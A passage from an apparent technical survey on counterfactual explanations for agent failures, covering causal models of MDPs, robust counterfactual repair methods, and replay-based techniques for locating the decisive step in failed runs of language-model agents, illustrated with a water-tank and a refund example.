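Without a seed, we have to infer the noise. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and a noise term. For an MDP the main equation is

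next state = f(state, action, U)

where U stands for everything else that affects the next state. Once U is known, f leaves nothing to chance. Oberst and Sontag use the standard three steps to answer a counterfactual question:

1. Infer which values of U fit what happened, and how likely each of them is.
2. Replace the action.
3. Recompute the next state with the new action and the inferred noise.

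For the tank, U could be "the pump is jammed" or "the pump is working". The log shows that the pump was working in steps 1 to 3. The agent did not pump in steps 4 and 5, so the log does not show whether the pump was working then, and the chance of a jam in those steps stays at one in ten. Recomputing the level gives the 0.81 above.

A world model, which is a neural network that predicts how an environment will develop, can continue the run after a different action, but comparing its prediction with the log does not replace inferring the noise. Without a sound inference of the noise, the result is "only conditional generation with causal language attached", according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). The paper gives the example of a robot's grasp. Changing the direction of the grasp should change how the object moves, but not its mass or friction. If the two predicted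 futures differ in such background facts, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the grasp.

Some recent systems keep the background fixed. *WhatIf* (2026) compares a robot's possible actions in futures that share one inferred situation, whereas the agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 sample a separate future for each action. Sharing the situation makes comparisons less noisy, although an earlier method of this kind needed a correct causal simulator. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model to edit the observed trajectory instead of predicting a new one. This can be easier to learn when the environment is more complex than the actions, because the model can copy whatever the action does not affect.

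### The Gumbel-max model

The data from an MDP give the probability of each next state but not the function f. Oberst and Sontag therefore proposed a function that works for any finite list of next states, and many later methods adopted it:

next state = the state s with the largest value of log P(s | state, action) + U(s)

Each possible next state s receives a random bonus U(s) from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the largest sum of log probability and bonus is selected. With Gumbel bonuses, each state is selected with exactly its own probability. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep only the sets of bonuses that select the recorded state, switch to the probabilities for the other action, and see which state is selected now. Programs typically draw about a thousand such sets and count how often each state is selected.

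Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from the recorded state to another state only if the new action makes the other state more likely relative to the recorded one. In their four-state example, the new action leaves the probability of state 2 at 0.25 and lowers that of state 3 from 0.3 to 0.25. A change from state 2 to state 3 would be odd, and stability excludes it. A change from state 2 to state 4 remains possible because the probability of state 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

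Stability does not prevent every odd answer. In the alternative run of the tank, the agent pumps at level 0 in step 3, and the level rises to 1 if the pump works. In the failed run, the agent pumped at level 2 in that step, and the pump worked. The Gumbel-max formula slightly lowers the probability that the pump would have worked at level 0, from 0.9 to 0.89, although one would expect the success at level 2 to raise it. This happens because the bonuses belong to next states and not to causes such as jams. A jam at level 2 would have taken the tank to level 1, so the fact that the tank did not go there makes a high bonus for level 1 less likely. The same bonus applies when the agent pumps at level 0, where reaching level 1 means that the pump worked.

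This error is small, and a modeller who knows about jams can avoid it by modelling them explicitly. But with a learned model of a patient or of traffic, the equivalent of a jam may be unknown.

### The best outcome with at most k changes

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses this model to search for small changes to a given trajectory. Its algorithm finds the highest expected reward the agent could have obtained by changing at most k of its actions.

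The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For every state, every number of remaining steps and every number c of remaining changes, it compares two options:

- keep the logged action, and continue with c changes;
- take the best other action, and continue with c − 1 changes.

The method stores the better value and moves one step back. With n states, m actions and T steps, the amount of computation is proportional to n²mTk, so the method is fast when there are few states.

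Finding the closest passing run is a slightly different problem, because we need the smallest k that gives an acceptable outcome. We can find it from the same table of values by checking each k in turn, starting from 0. To handle a safety specification, we can set the reward to −1 when the agent first violates it and 0 otherwise, so that the expected total reward is minus the probability of violating it.

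The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the best action can depend on chance events that can't be determined from the log. One failure can therefore have several explanations. In an artificial environment, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew rapidly with k when the environment was very unpredictable.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also applied the method to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 themes a therapist could choose for a session. For most patients, changing a few themes would have improved the expected outcome only modestly, though the gain exceeded 3% for 20% of them. For one patient, the gain was 9.5%. The changes suggested for that patient clustered around the session at which the patient had begun to get worse, and replaced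 work on thought patterns with work on activity. A clinical psychologist considered these changes sensible, which is some evidence from a single case that the method can find reasonable advice. The researchers acknowledge that the usefulness of the explanations depends crucially on the causal model they assumed.

Because the algorithm counts changes from the log, when it leaves an action unchanged it repeats what the agent did at that step, even if the agent would now be in a different state. In the tank that never jams, leaving out the first pumping prevents the overflow only because the agent stops pumping after step 3 in the log. If the agent had followed its policy after that change, it would have pumped again in step 4 and overflowed the tank.

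Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) extended the method to states described by continuous measurements in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*. They assumed that each recorded step fits exactly one value of the noise, so the replay involves no chance. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's organ-failure score will be 8 after the treatment given, and the recorded score is 9. If the noise is added to the prediction, it must have been +1. With the same noise, a treatment with a predicted score of 6 has a counterfactual score of 7.

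Although the replay becomes simpler, the search becomes harder. The algorithm can no longer fill in a table of states, because each sequence of actions can lead to a state that no other sequence reaches. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard and therefore use A* search, which explores the most promising sequences first and is still guaranteed to find the best answer. For 12 steps and three changes, there were more than 3 million possible sequences, but the search took about as much work as checking 7,355.

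Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the method on the records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Changing at most three treatment decisions would have improved the total organ-failure score by a median of 5%, and by at least 15% for 176 patients. They take the low median to mean that most treatment was already close to optimal, but it could also mean that their model underestimates what treatment can do. The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' health, which is a strong assumption in intensive care.

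### What the data leave open

Suppose the recorded step, which led to the failure, had a probability of 0.5. Another action would have led to safety with probability 0.6, and the two actions share no possible next states. How much can the probability that the other action would have been safe on this occasion vary between causal models that fit the same data?

If the noise has 100 equally likely values and the recorded step happens with 50 of them, we know that one of those 50 occurred. The other action is safe with 60 of the 100, but we cannot tell from the data which 60.

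- At best, the 60 include all of the 50, and the other action would certainly have been safe.
- At worst, the 60 include all the values we have ruled out. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are then safe, and the probability is 10/50, or 0.2.

The answer can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and more data would not narrow this range. The Gumbel-max model gives exactly 0.6, the same as a forecast for a new run, because it treats next states as unrelated when the two actions do not share them. A tool that reports only 0.6 hides this range from its users.

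The range is narrow when both outcomes are nearly certain. If the recorded step had a probability of 0.9 and the other action is safe with probability 0.95, the probability that it would have been safe in the recorded run is between 0.94 and 1. But auditors often have to explain rare accidents, where the range can be much wider. If the recorded step had a probability of only 0.1, the range for the same alternative is 0.5 to 1, because all five unsafe values of the noise could be among the ten that fit the record. Uncertainty also accumulates over time. If two consecutive steps each have a range of 0.2 to 1, the probability that both go well is between 0.04 and 1.

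*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives formulas for the ends of these ranges. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the MDP. Using the formulas was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

When the two actions do share possible next states, the ranges are often too wide to be useful. Lally and colleagues therefore assume that the causal model satisfies counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the recorded next state is at least as likely in the alternative as in a new run, and a state that the recorded action could have reached but didn't is no more likely in the alternative than in a new run.

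In one example, a forecast for a new run gives two possible next states probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The recorded action could have led to either state but led to a third. Without assumptions, each counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65, which makes one of the unobserved states more likely than before. With both assumptions, the only possible probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

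These assumptions are plausible, but they can exclude the correct model. In the tank example, they put the probability of reaching level 1 in step 3 of the alternative run between 0.89 and 0.9. If a jam is a mechanical event that does not depend on the water level, the true probability is 1, because we know the pump was working. As with the Gumbel-max model, the error arises because level 1 was reachable in the failed run only through a jam, so monotonicity prevents level 1 from becoming more likely. A result for "all compatible models" covers only models that meet the assumptions, so an auditor should check whether a model of the system's known machinery meets them.

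### The fewest changes that work under every compatible model

An MDP's probabilities are usually estimates, which adds a second source of uncertainty. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) deals with both at once, using interval MDPs, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one.

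In the example with 0.5 and 0.6, suppose we know each probability only to within 0.05. In the worst case, the recorded step had probability 0.45 and the other action is safe with probability 0.55. Out of 100 equally likely noise values, the recorded step then rules out 55, which could include all 55 safe ones. The range for the answer therefore grows from 0.2–1 to 0–1, so the data no longer constrain it.

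Their method looks for the smallest number of changed actions, k*, with which the expected reward reaches a chosen threshold λ under every compatible model. It has four stages:

1. Estimate an interval for each transition probability from recorded trajectories, such that all the intervals are correct together with a chosen confidence, 90% in the experiments.
2. For each step of the failed trajectory, calculate the range of counterfactual probabilities for every state and action. If the alternative run is in the recorded state and takes the recorded action, the recorded next state has probability 1.
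3. Work backwards through the steps, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, with a counter for the remaining changes. For each action, use the probabilities within the ranges that give the lowest expected reward, and keep the action for which this worst case is best.
4. Find the smallest k for which the worst-case value from the starting state is at least λ. This is k*.

Written as a formula, with aₜ for the logged action at step t, stage 3 calculates

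V(s, t, k) = max over actions a of min over allowed probabilities P of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) · V(s′, t+1, k′) ]

where R is the reward and the sum covers all next states s′. The new counter k′ equals k if a = aₜ, and k − 1 otherwise. When k is 0, only the logged action is available.

For the tank with the unreliable pump, k* is 1 if we require certainty that the tank will not overflow. With only two pumpings, the level cannot exceed 2 whatever the pump does, so the choice of causal model makes no difference. That choice matters more when a repair can fail by chance, such as a manoeuvre that usually avoids a collision.

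The method may report a larger k* than necessary, because the worst case in stage 3 may combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce together. The reported policy still reaches λ as long as the intervals and the two assumptions are correct.

However, λ is a threshold for an average. In an environment that gives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and −100 for a disaster, a policy could pass while still causing disasters quite often. For auditing a safety rule, a reward that only penalises violations is better, because λ then limits the probability of failure. Lally and colleagues say that their method can handle requirements to reach one set of states while avoiding another. They leave more complex temporal logic specifications to future work, so the method does not yet cover most of the specifications that a model checker can handle.

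### Tests on grids, a frozen lake and an aircraft

The experiments used small simulated environments whose true probabilities were known. In GridWorld, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid to reach a goal worth 100 and must avoid a fire that carries a penalty of 100. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.4 in the other, and otherwise moves in a random direction. In Frozen Lake, the agent must fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole, and in Aircraft, it must avoid another plane.

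In each environment, Lally and colleagues took 100 trajectories from a deliberately flawed policy and computed improved policies from estimated probabilities. They then measured how well these policies would do under the worst causal model that fits the true probabilities.

| Environment | True probabilities known | Lally and colleagues | Gumbel-max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GridWorld, 0.9 | 283 | 283 | 227 |
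| GridWorld, 0.4 | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.80 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Estimating the probabilities barely reduced performance except in Aircraft, while relying on the Gumbel-max model reduced it a lot in every environment. The test favours the new method, which optimises exactly this worst case. It shows how much can go wrong if the Gumbel-max model is false, but not how often it is false. The policies in this test could change all but one of the logged actions, so the table concerns robustness rather than small changes. Results varied widely between trajectories, especially in Aircraft, where the standard deviations were 344 for the new method and 408 for Gumbel-max.

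In a separate test, the new method's k* was about equal to the number of changes needed under the true probabilities, or slightly higher. The Gumbel-max model's k* was often too low, particularly in Aircraft and in the GridWorld with reliable movement. Underestimating k* is the more dangerous error for an auditor, who would conclude that a failure was easier to avoid than it was.

For one GridWorld trajectory that ended in the fire, the diagnosis depends on what counts as success. With one change, the best policy alters the second action so that the agent moves back towards the start. Most of the resulting runs avoid the fire, but none reaches the goal. With two changes, the policy instead alters the action that led into the fire, and more than 60% of the runs reach the goal. An auditor who asks only for safety would identify the second action as the mistake, but one who also wants the agent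 to finish its task would identify a later action and would probably find that diagnosis more useful. Retreating towards the start meets the specification by giving up the task, as the pump agent does when it shuts down the whole plant.

The formulas also made larger problems feasible. Calculating the counterfactual probabilities for Aircraft took 10 seconds, compared with 293 seconds for the Gumbel-max model. The calculation took 141 seconds for a simulation of sepsis treatment, while the Gumbel-max calculation was too slow to complete. The method still requires discrete, fully observable states and assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes.

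### Several repairs for one failure

All these methods return one best policy for each k, although several repairs may be equally small. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) instead searches for a varied set of alternative action sequences. It needs a simulator that can repeat the random events of the failed run.

ACTER requires every alternative action sequence to avoid the failure under the same random events as the recorded run. Among these, it looks for sequences that change few actions, change them by small amounts, change recent actions rather than early ones, and are also likely to succeed when the random events differ. Because these aims conflict, ACTER scores each one separately. It starts with slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, repeatedly mixes and mutates the best ones, and finally keeps the sequences that no other sequence beats on every aim.

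Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes of a simulated car and compared it with five simpler methods, each of which picks one important action and tries random replacements. ACTER found a repair for 89% of the crashes, while the best simpler method found one for 53%. ACTER found an average of 2.36 repairs per crash. Its repairs avoided a crash 85% of the time under new behaviour by the other drivers, compared with at most 76% for the simpler methods.

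In a second test, the failure was the death of a simulated tomato plant. ACTER found a repair for all 62 deaths, but the reported success rate under new weather was 0 for ACTER and for every other method that found any repairs. Each repair showed how a plant could have survived the weather it had, but was not a reliable way to keep other plants alive. The results would have looked perfect if success under new weather had not been measured separately.

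ACTER doesn't necessarily find the smallest repair. For the tomato plant, two of the simpler methods repaired at least 90% of the failures by changing one action in ten, whereas ACTER's repairs changed about four in ten on average. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute this to ACTER's multiple aims, which lead it to keep some sequences that are good in other respects. An auditor who wants the closest passing run can pick the repair in ACTER's set with the fewest changes, but an evolutionary search can't prove that no smaller one exists.

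### Continuous actions and limited searches

When actions are quantities, such as doses of insulin, counting changed actions is too crude, because a tiny adjustment counts as much as a tenfold overdose. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure each change relative to the original action:

distance = sum over all steps of |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

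Here a is the original action, a′ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose from 10 to 11 therefore scores about the same as changing it from 1 to 1.1. But if δ is 0.01, giving a dose of 0.1 where the agent gave none scores 10, about a hundred times the score for the change from 1 to 1.1. The measure gives very high scores to actions added where the agent did nothing, so it is a poor choice when the suspected mistake is an omission.

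The method trains a new policy that earns the usual reward minus a penalty for this distance. The user can also require the policy to follow a fixed rule in some states, such as giving a set dose of insulin whenever blood sugar is below a certain level. One policy works for a whole set of trajectories, and the method needs no causal model.

The method has no causal model, so each alternative starts from the same state as the original trajectory but draws new noise. Dong and colleagues count a success if at least one of several attempts earns more reward than the original, however small the gain. In a simulated moon landing, their method succeeded for 81% of the trajectories, while rerunning the policy that had produced them succeeded for 61%. A better result may therefore come from the new noise or from random variation in the actions, and the measure cannot distinguish such results from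 real repairs. Repeating the original actions many times with new noise would show how often the failure disappears without changing them.

A more practical problem with complex simulators is that each attempted change takes time to simulate. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore divides the search into two stages. The first finds minimal sets of elements whose modification changes the outcome of a failed run, and the second uses these sets to generate passing runs. With a limit of 400 simulations per failure, this method produced the closest passing runs in almost every setting. DeCaF, a rival method that learns where to search from earlier passing and failing runs, generally came second. The two methods had the same budget but found passing runs at different distances, which shows that the "closest" run from a limited search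 is only the closest one that search found.

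## Re-running a language-model agent from a changed step

Most agents that auditors now examine are language models connected to tools. At each step, the model reads the record of the run so far and writes its next action, such as a database query or an email. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The agent's state includes everything it has read, so no one can list all its possible states or search all its possible runs, but an auditor can run the agent again.

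The usual procedure keeps the failed run up to some step, replaces the action at that step, and lets the same agent continue on its own. If the new run meets the safety specification, the original action is a candidate explanation of the failure.

### What takes the place of distance

One measure of closeness is the number of steps edited. In tests with *VERSE* (2026), a tool for improving the software around an agent, editing a single step turned 50.3% of 298 failed runs into successes. Allowing up to five edits raised this to 67.1%, with an average of 1.65 edits.

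Another measure is the size of each edit. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions of a step position by position, counts the matching tokens (words or pieces of words), and subtracts a penalty for a change in length. Like Hamming distance, this exaggerates insertions. For example, "refund order 7" and "do not refund order 7" match at no position. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore also tried an edit distance. When several replacements for a step worked, the same one scored best on both measures 96% of the time on school mathematics, but only 58% on two web-search benchmarks.

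Neither measure includes what happens after the edit, and including it would not work because the edited run can diverge from the original almost immediately. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the first action a web agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the original and edited runs chose the same action only about a quarter of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words.

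Like any limited search, this one may miss a smaller repair. The agent also usually continues differently each time, even after the same edit, so estimating an edit's success rate takes many re-runs.

### Three definitions of the decisive step

*Causal Agent Replay* (CAR; Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model in which the agent draws each action at random from options that depend on its record. CAR can force a particular action, change a tool's reply, edit the record or swap the model, but its basic test only restores the record before step k, lets the agent decide again and continues the run to the end. The test repeats this many times. The effect of step k is the difference between the observed outcome and the average outcome of the re-runs.

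These effects are hard to compare because deciding step k again also means deciding every later step again. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem important only because the agent gets a second chance at the step that mattered. To address this, Shah chooses the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. After that "point of commitment", deciding again no longer rescues the run.

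This rule picks one step even when two were needed for the failure, so CAR also estimates each step's Shapley value. The calculation fixes steps to the agent's original actions one at a time, in random order, while the agent decides the remaining steps again. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in the probability of failure when that step is fixed.

Shah tested CAR on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when decided again, so the run fails with probability 0.09 if neither is held fixed. Holding one of them at its wrong choice raises this to 0.3, an increase of 0.21, and then holding the other raises it to 1, an increase of 0.7. Either step is equally likely to be held first, so each step's share is the average of the two increases, 0.455. CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0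 for the third. Testing the steps separately gives effects of 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to more than the total increase of 0.91. Shah's tests used only artificial runs with known causes, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how well CAR diagnoses real failures.

CausalFlow uses a language model to write three small corrections for each step except the last, without considering what the agent might have done instead. A step scores 1 if any of its corrections makes the run pass, and the successful correction with the smallest edit becomes the repair for that step.

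Bonagiri and colleagues report that CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) in mathematics, programming and two kinds of web search. They tested repairs by executing the result only in programming. For the other 354 repairs, a language model judged whether the run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each of the two search benchmarks by hand and agreed with 91% and 86% of the judgments they could settle. In programming, a method that let the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow. Its larger edits fixed more programs but were less useful for locating the mistake.

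*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal action, and then continuing as usual, turns failure into success. The paper's tool, AgentLocate, uses a language model to estimate from the log which step meets this definition, without re-running anything. It then uses other prompts to check the answer and trains the model on the resulting criticism.

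Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that re-running could confirm one for only 11.1% of failures on the agent benchmark τ-bench. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

### One refund and three answers

Suppose a customer asks for €80 back for a jacket bought 40 days ago. The current policy allows refunds for 30 days, but an outdated policy still on file allows 60. The agent is equally likely to open either one. If it reads the current policy, it refuses. If it reads the outdated one, it has a 40% chance of later looking for a newer version and refusing, and otherwise it approves the refund. After approving a refund, it always pays and then sends a confirmation. In the failed run, it read the outdated policy and paid.

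| Step in the failed run | Failure rate if the agent decides again | Failure rate after the ideal action | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. opens the outdated policy | 30% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 2. looks up the order | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 3. approves the refund | 60% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 4. pays €80 | 100% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 5. confirms by email | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Xia and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one at which the ideal action prevents the payment, which is step 1 here. CAR's rule selects step 3, because deciding again from step 4 onward does not change the outcome. CausalFlow gives steps 1, 3 and 4 a positive score if it generates the right corrections.

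It may well add step 2. Looking up the order was correct, and rewording the lookup changes nothing. But if the agent continues the run itself, it reaches step 3 again and has a 40% chance of refusing. The probability that at least one of three attempts passes is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

Each answer suggests a different remedy. An auditor who blames step 1 would delete the old policy, one who blames step 3 would train the agent to look for updates, and one who blames step 4 would add a check to the payment tool. All three could be worthwhile, so the disagreement is partly about what the auditor can change.

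The smallest edit is the least informative. Changing the amount in step 4 from 80 to 0 replaces a single number and makes the run pass any test that only forbids improper payments, but it doesn't explain why the agent considered the refund justified.

The Shapley values are also problematic because they give the payment as much credit as the approval. Holding either one fixed guarantees the failure, whatever else the agent decides. Yet Shah argues that blaming the call that issues a refund is a category error, since the call only carries out an earlier decision. CAR's two methods can therefore disagree about the same run.

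The step that CAR's rule selects also depends on the number of re-runs. Suppose the agent had a 2% chance of still refusing at step 4. Ten re-runs would probably all fail, and the rule would select step 3 as the point of commitment. A thousand re-runs would include about 20 refusals, enough to distinguish the effect from zero, and the rule would select step 4. Requiring a minimum effect, such as 10 percentage points, would prevent this.

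### Judging the step by reading alone

Asking a language model to read the log and find where the run went wrong takes much less computation than re-running the agent. The standard test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% for finding the exact step.

Newer results are better but still low. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three models judging the log step by step found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. AgentLocate reached 38% on the automatically generated part of Who&When and, with a different way of reading the log, 37.5% on the longer, hand-crafted part. The test sets were so small that a single run changed these figures by two to four percentage points.

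Part of the problem is the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Numbering the steps and reminding GPT-4o of the annotators' instructions raised its accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 6% to 24%.

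A high score on such a benchmark can also mislead. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *ReplayRCA* that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on several existing benchmarks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* explains that where few failures have a real decisive step, the label usually marks where the agent gave up.

Planting errors gives more reliable labels for the faulty step. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed. But planting an error can leave other clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

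### Was it the edit or the second attempt?

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo. For every edit, they also restore the same step, repeat the agent's original action and let the agent continue. They run the edit and the placebo five times each, and score the edit by its success rate minus the placebo's.

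The experiment used 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, selected because the agents failed these tasks repeatedly. Even so, repeating the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 language models, asked to choose one step and one new action, improved on its placebo by 51.3 percentage points. Five of the runs still failed whichever model chose the change, and may have needed more than one correction. When asked about the same runs again, one model chose the same step only 74% of the time.

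In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email in step 43, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five re-runs. Another model changed the refund in step 42, and the agent failed every time. When the original refund was repeated as a placebo, the agent succeeded in three of five re-runs, so the change probably did harm. Without the placebo, it would have looked as if the change had no effect.

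The DoVer method lacks such a control. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes a mistake in each, edits the instructions or plan at that point, and continues the run from there three times. If at least two of the three re-runs succeed, the proposed mistake counts as validated. Ma and colleagues report success in 18% to 28% of re-runs on general assistant tasks and 49% on mathematics problems. However, *MASIF* (2026) tested the same combination of mathematics problems and agent software and found that 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when continued without any edit. Correcting a step brought no clear further benefit for this combination, though it did for four of the seven tested. The two studies may have used different language models, so their rates are not directly comparable, but most of DoVer's success on mathematics could be due to re-running alone.

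An agent that recovers unaided 42.1% of the time would succeed in at least two of three re-runs 38% of the time, and in at least one of three 81% of the time. Both DoVer's rule and CausalFlow's would therefore often credit a recovery to an edit that had no effect. But Canale and Soulis report that unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9% of the failures collected for *Repair or Resample?* (2026). Because the rate varies, an auditor has to measure it for the agent at hand.

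Results can vary between re-runs even when the model's random choice of words is turned off. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a model solved a task when it received all the information at once but did worse when the information arrived over several messages. The paper's method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", resends the user's recorded messages and lets the model answer again. In 48.4% of 157 conversations that had ended in outright failure, at least one replacement led to success, and often several improved the result. But when Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the most influential replacements with randomness set to zero, only 71.7% had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs.

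For one model, they also compared Turn Surgery with continuing from the unedited reply. The edits still raised the average score, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 127 made no difference and 35 did harm.

### Edits the agent would never have made

A repair can succeed by using knowledge that the agent didn't have. CausalFlow's prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the success rate of proposed corrections fell from 63% to 41% on one web-search benchmark and from 65% to 59% on the other, but it did not fall in mathematics or programming. On the search tasks, some repairs may show only that the agent would have succeeded if someone had told it where to look. Xia and colleagues' definition has the same problem, because the ideal action comes from an all-knowing adviser.

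*ToolAnchor* (2026) describes how to avoid hindsight by writing the replacement action using only what the agent had seen by that step. Canale and Soulis show their models the whole failed run, but limit how much hindsight reaches the agent by deleting or shortening free text in the replacement action, so that the edit cannot pass instructions to the agent.

CAR's basic test avoids the problem because the agent generates every replacement itself, but this means the test cannot find a repair the agent would never attempt. If the refund agent always opened the outdated policy, having it decide step 1 again would only give it another chance at step 3, and the rule would never select step 1. A consistent mistake is therefore harder for CAR to detect than an occasional one, although it may be more serious.

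An agent may also fail to carry out the edit. Ma and colleagues classed between 29% and 67% of their tests on general assistant tasks as inconclusive, often for this reason. In one, the edited instruction was for a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. The test couldn't show whether the proposed mistake was the real one, but it did reveal the missing tool. After the researchers added it and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

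### Restoring the world before the edit

All these methods need the environment restored to its state before the edited step. If the agent has paid a refund, restoring the agent's record does not bring the money back, and the order may already be closed when the agent tries again. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, list hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on such comparisons, and conclude that text logs are not enough without the random seeds and snapshots of the environment. Shah demonstrates CAR only with simulated tools.

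Even in software work, where snapshots are easy to take, restoration often fails. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 coding runs could be replayed exactly. In the others, the median first mismatch came at step 17, typically because a command printed something unpredictable, such as a random token. The researchers excluded those runs because continuing from a different state "would measure a different history".

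## Testing whether the difference found is a cause

Every method so far produces a difference between a failed run and a similar run that passed. The failure depends on the whole difference, but not necessarily on each item in it. Parreaux and colleagues point out that Groce and colleagues look for causes but do not check whether a given formula is a cause. Because the causes are formulas that can describe a run in great detail, finding one reduces to finding a nearby passing run.

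Naming one event as the cause therefore requires a separate test. A few changes to the tank show when the nearest repair differs from the cause.

### Two pumps that do the same work

Give the tank a second pump, q. Either pump alone raises the level by 1 in a step, and both together also raise it by only 1. In the failed run, the agent ran both pumps for three steps and then neither:

{p, q} {p, q} {p, q} { }^ω

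Switching off p in step 2 doesn't help, because q still raises the level. The same is true of each of the other five pump actions. An auditor who tests each action separately gets six negative results and might conclude that nothing the agent did mattered. The smallest repair is to switch off both pumps in the same step, which can be done in any of three steps.

The temporal cause shows the redundancy:

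(p ∨ q) ∧ X (p ∨ q) ∧ X X (p ∨ q)

In the failed run, at least one pump ran in each of the first three steps. Any run with this property overflows, and so does any run closer to the failed one than such a run, since it keeps at least as many of the original pumpings. If a run has both pumps off in one of these steps, then making only that change to the failed run gives a passing run that is at least as close.

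Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares two forest fires that each follow a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. The first fire needed both, so removing either would have prevented it, and each is a cause. Either was enough for the second fire, so under his definition the cause is the pair, and the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause. Likewise, the two pumpings in step 2 are together a cause of the overflow, as are the pairs in steps 1 and 3.

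Finkbeiner and Siber prove that the two descriptions correspond when every variable has two values. We join the events within each of Halpern's causes by "or", then join the resulting groups by "and". If we leave aside the overflow and intermediate events such as the water level, the three pairs give exactly the formula above.

For the same run, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe would instead look for sufficient reasons, the smallest sets of events that guarantee the overflow. Any choice of one pump per step is such a set, so there are eight sets of three events each. A repair has to break all eight at once.

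The amount of redundancy can depend on a threshold. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80 kg, only A is. If 50 kg is enough, neither company is a cause alone, but the two together are. Halpern notes that in the 80 kg case the law would usually still count B as a contributor, and suggests handling this with separate, graded measures of responsibility and blame.

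To check for this, an auditor can remove suspected actions in groups as well as one at a time. If removing a group prevents the failure but removing any one member does not, the members are substitutes for one another. Shapley values alone do not show this, because p and q would get equal shares whether the overflow needed both pumps or either one was enough. Testing every pair takes 15 runs for six actions but 499,500 for a log of 1,000 actions, so without a complete model an auditor has to guess which actions could replace each other.

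### A backup pump that never ran

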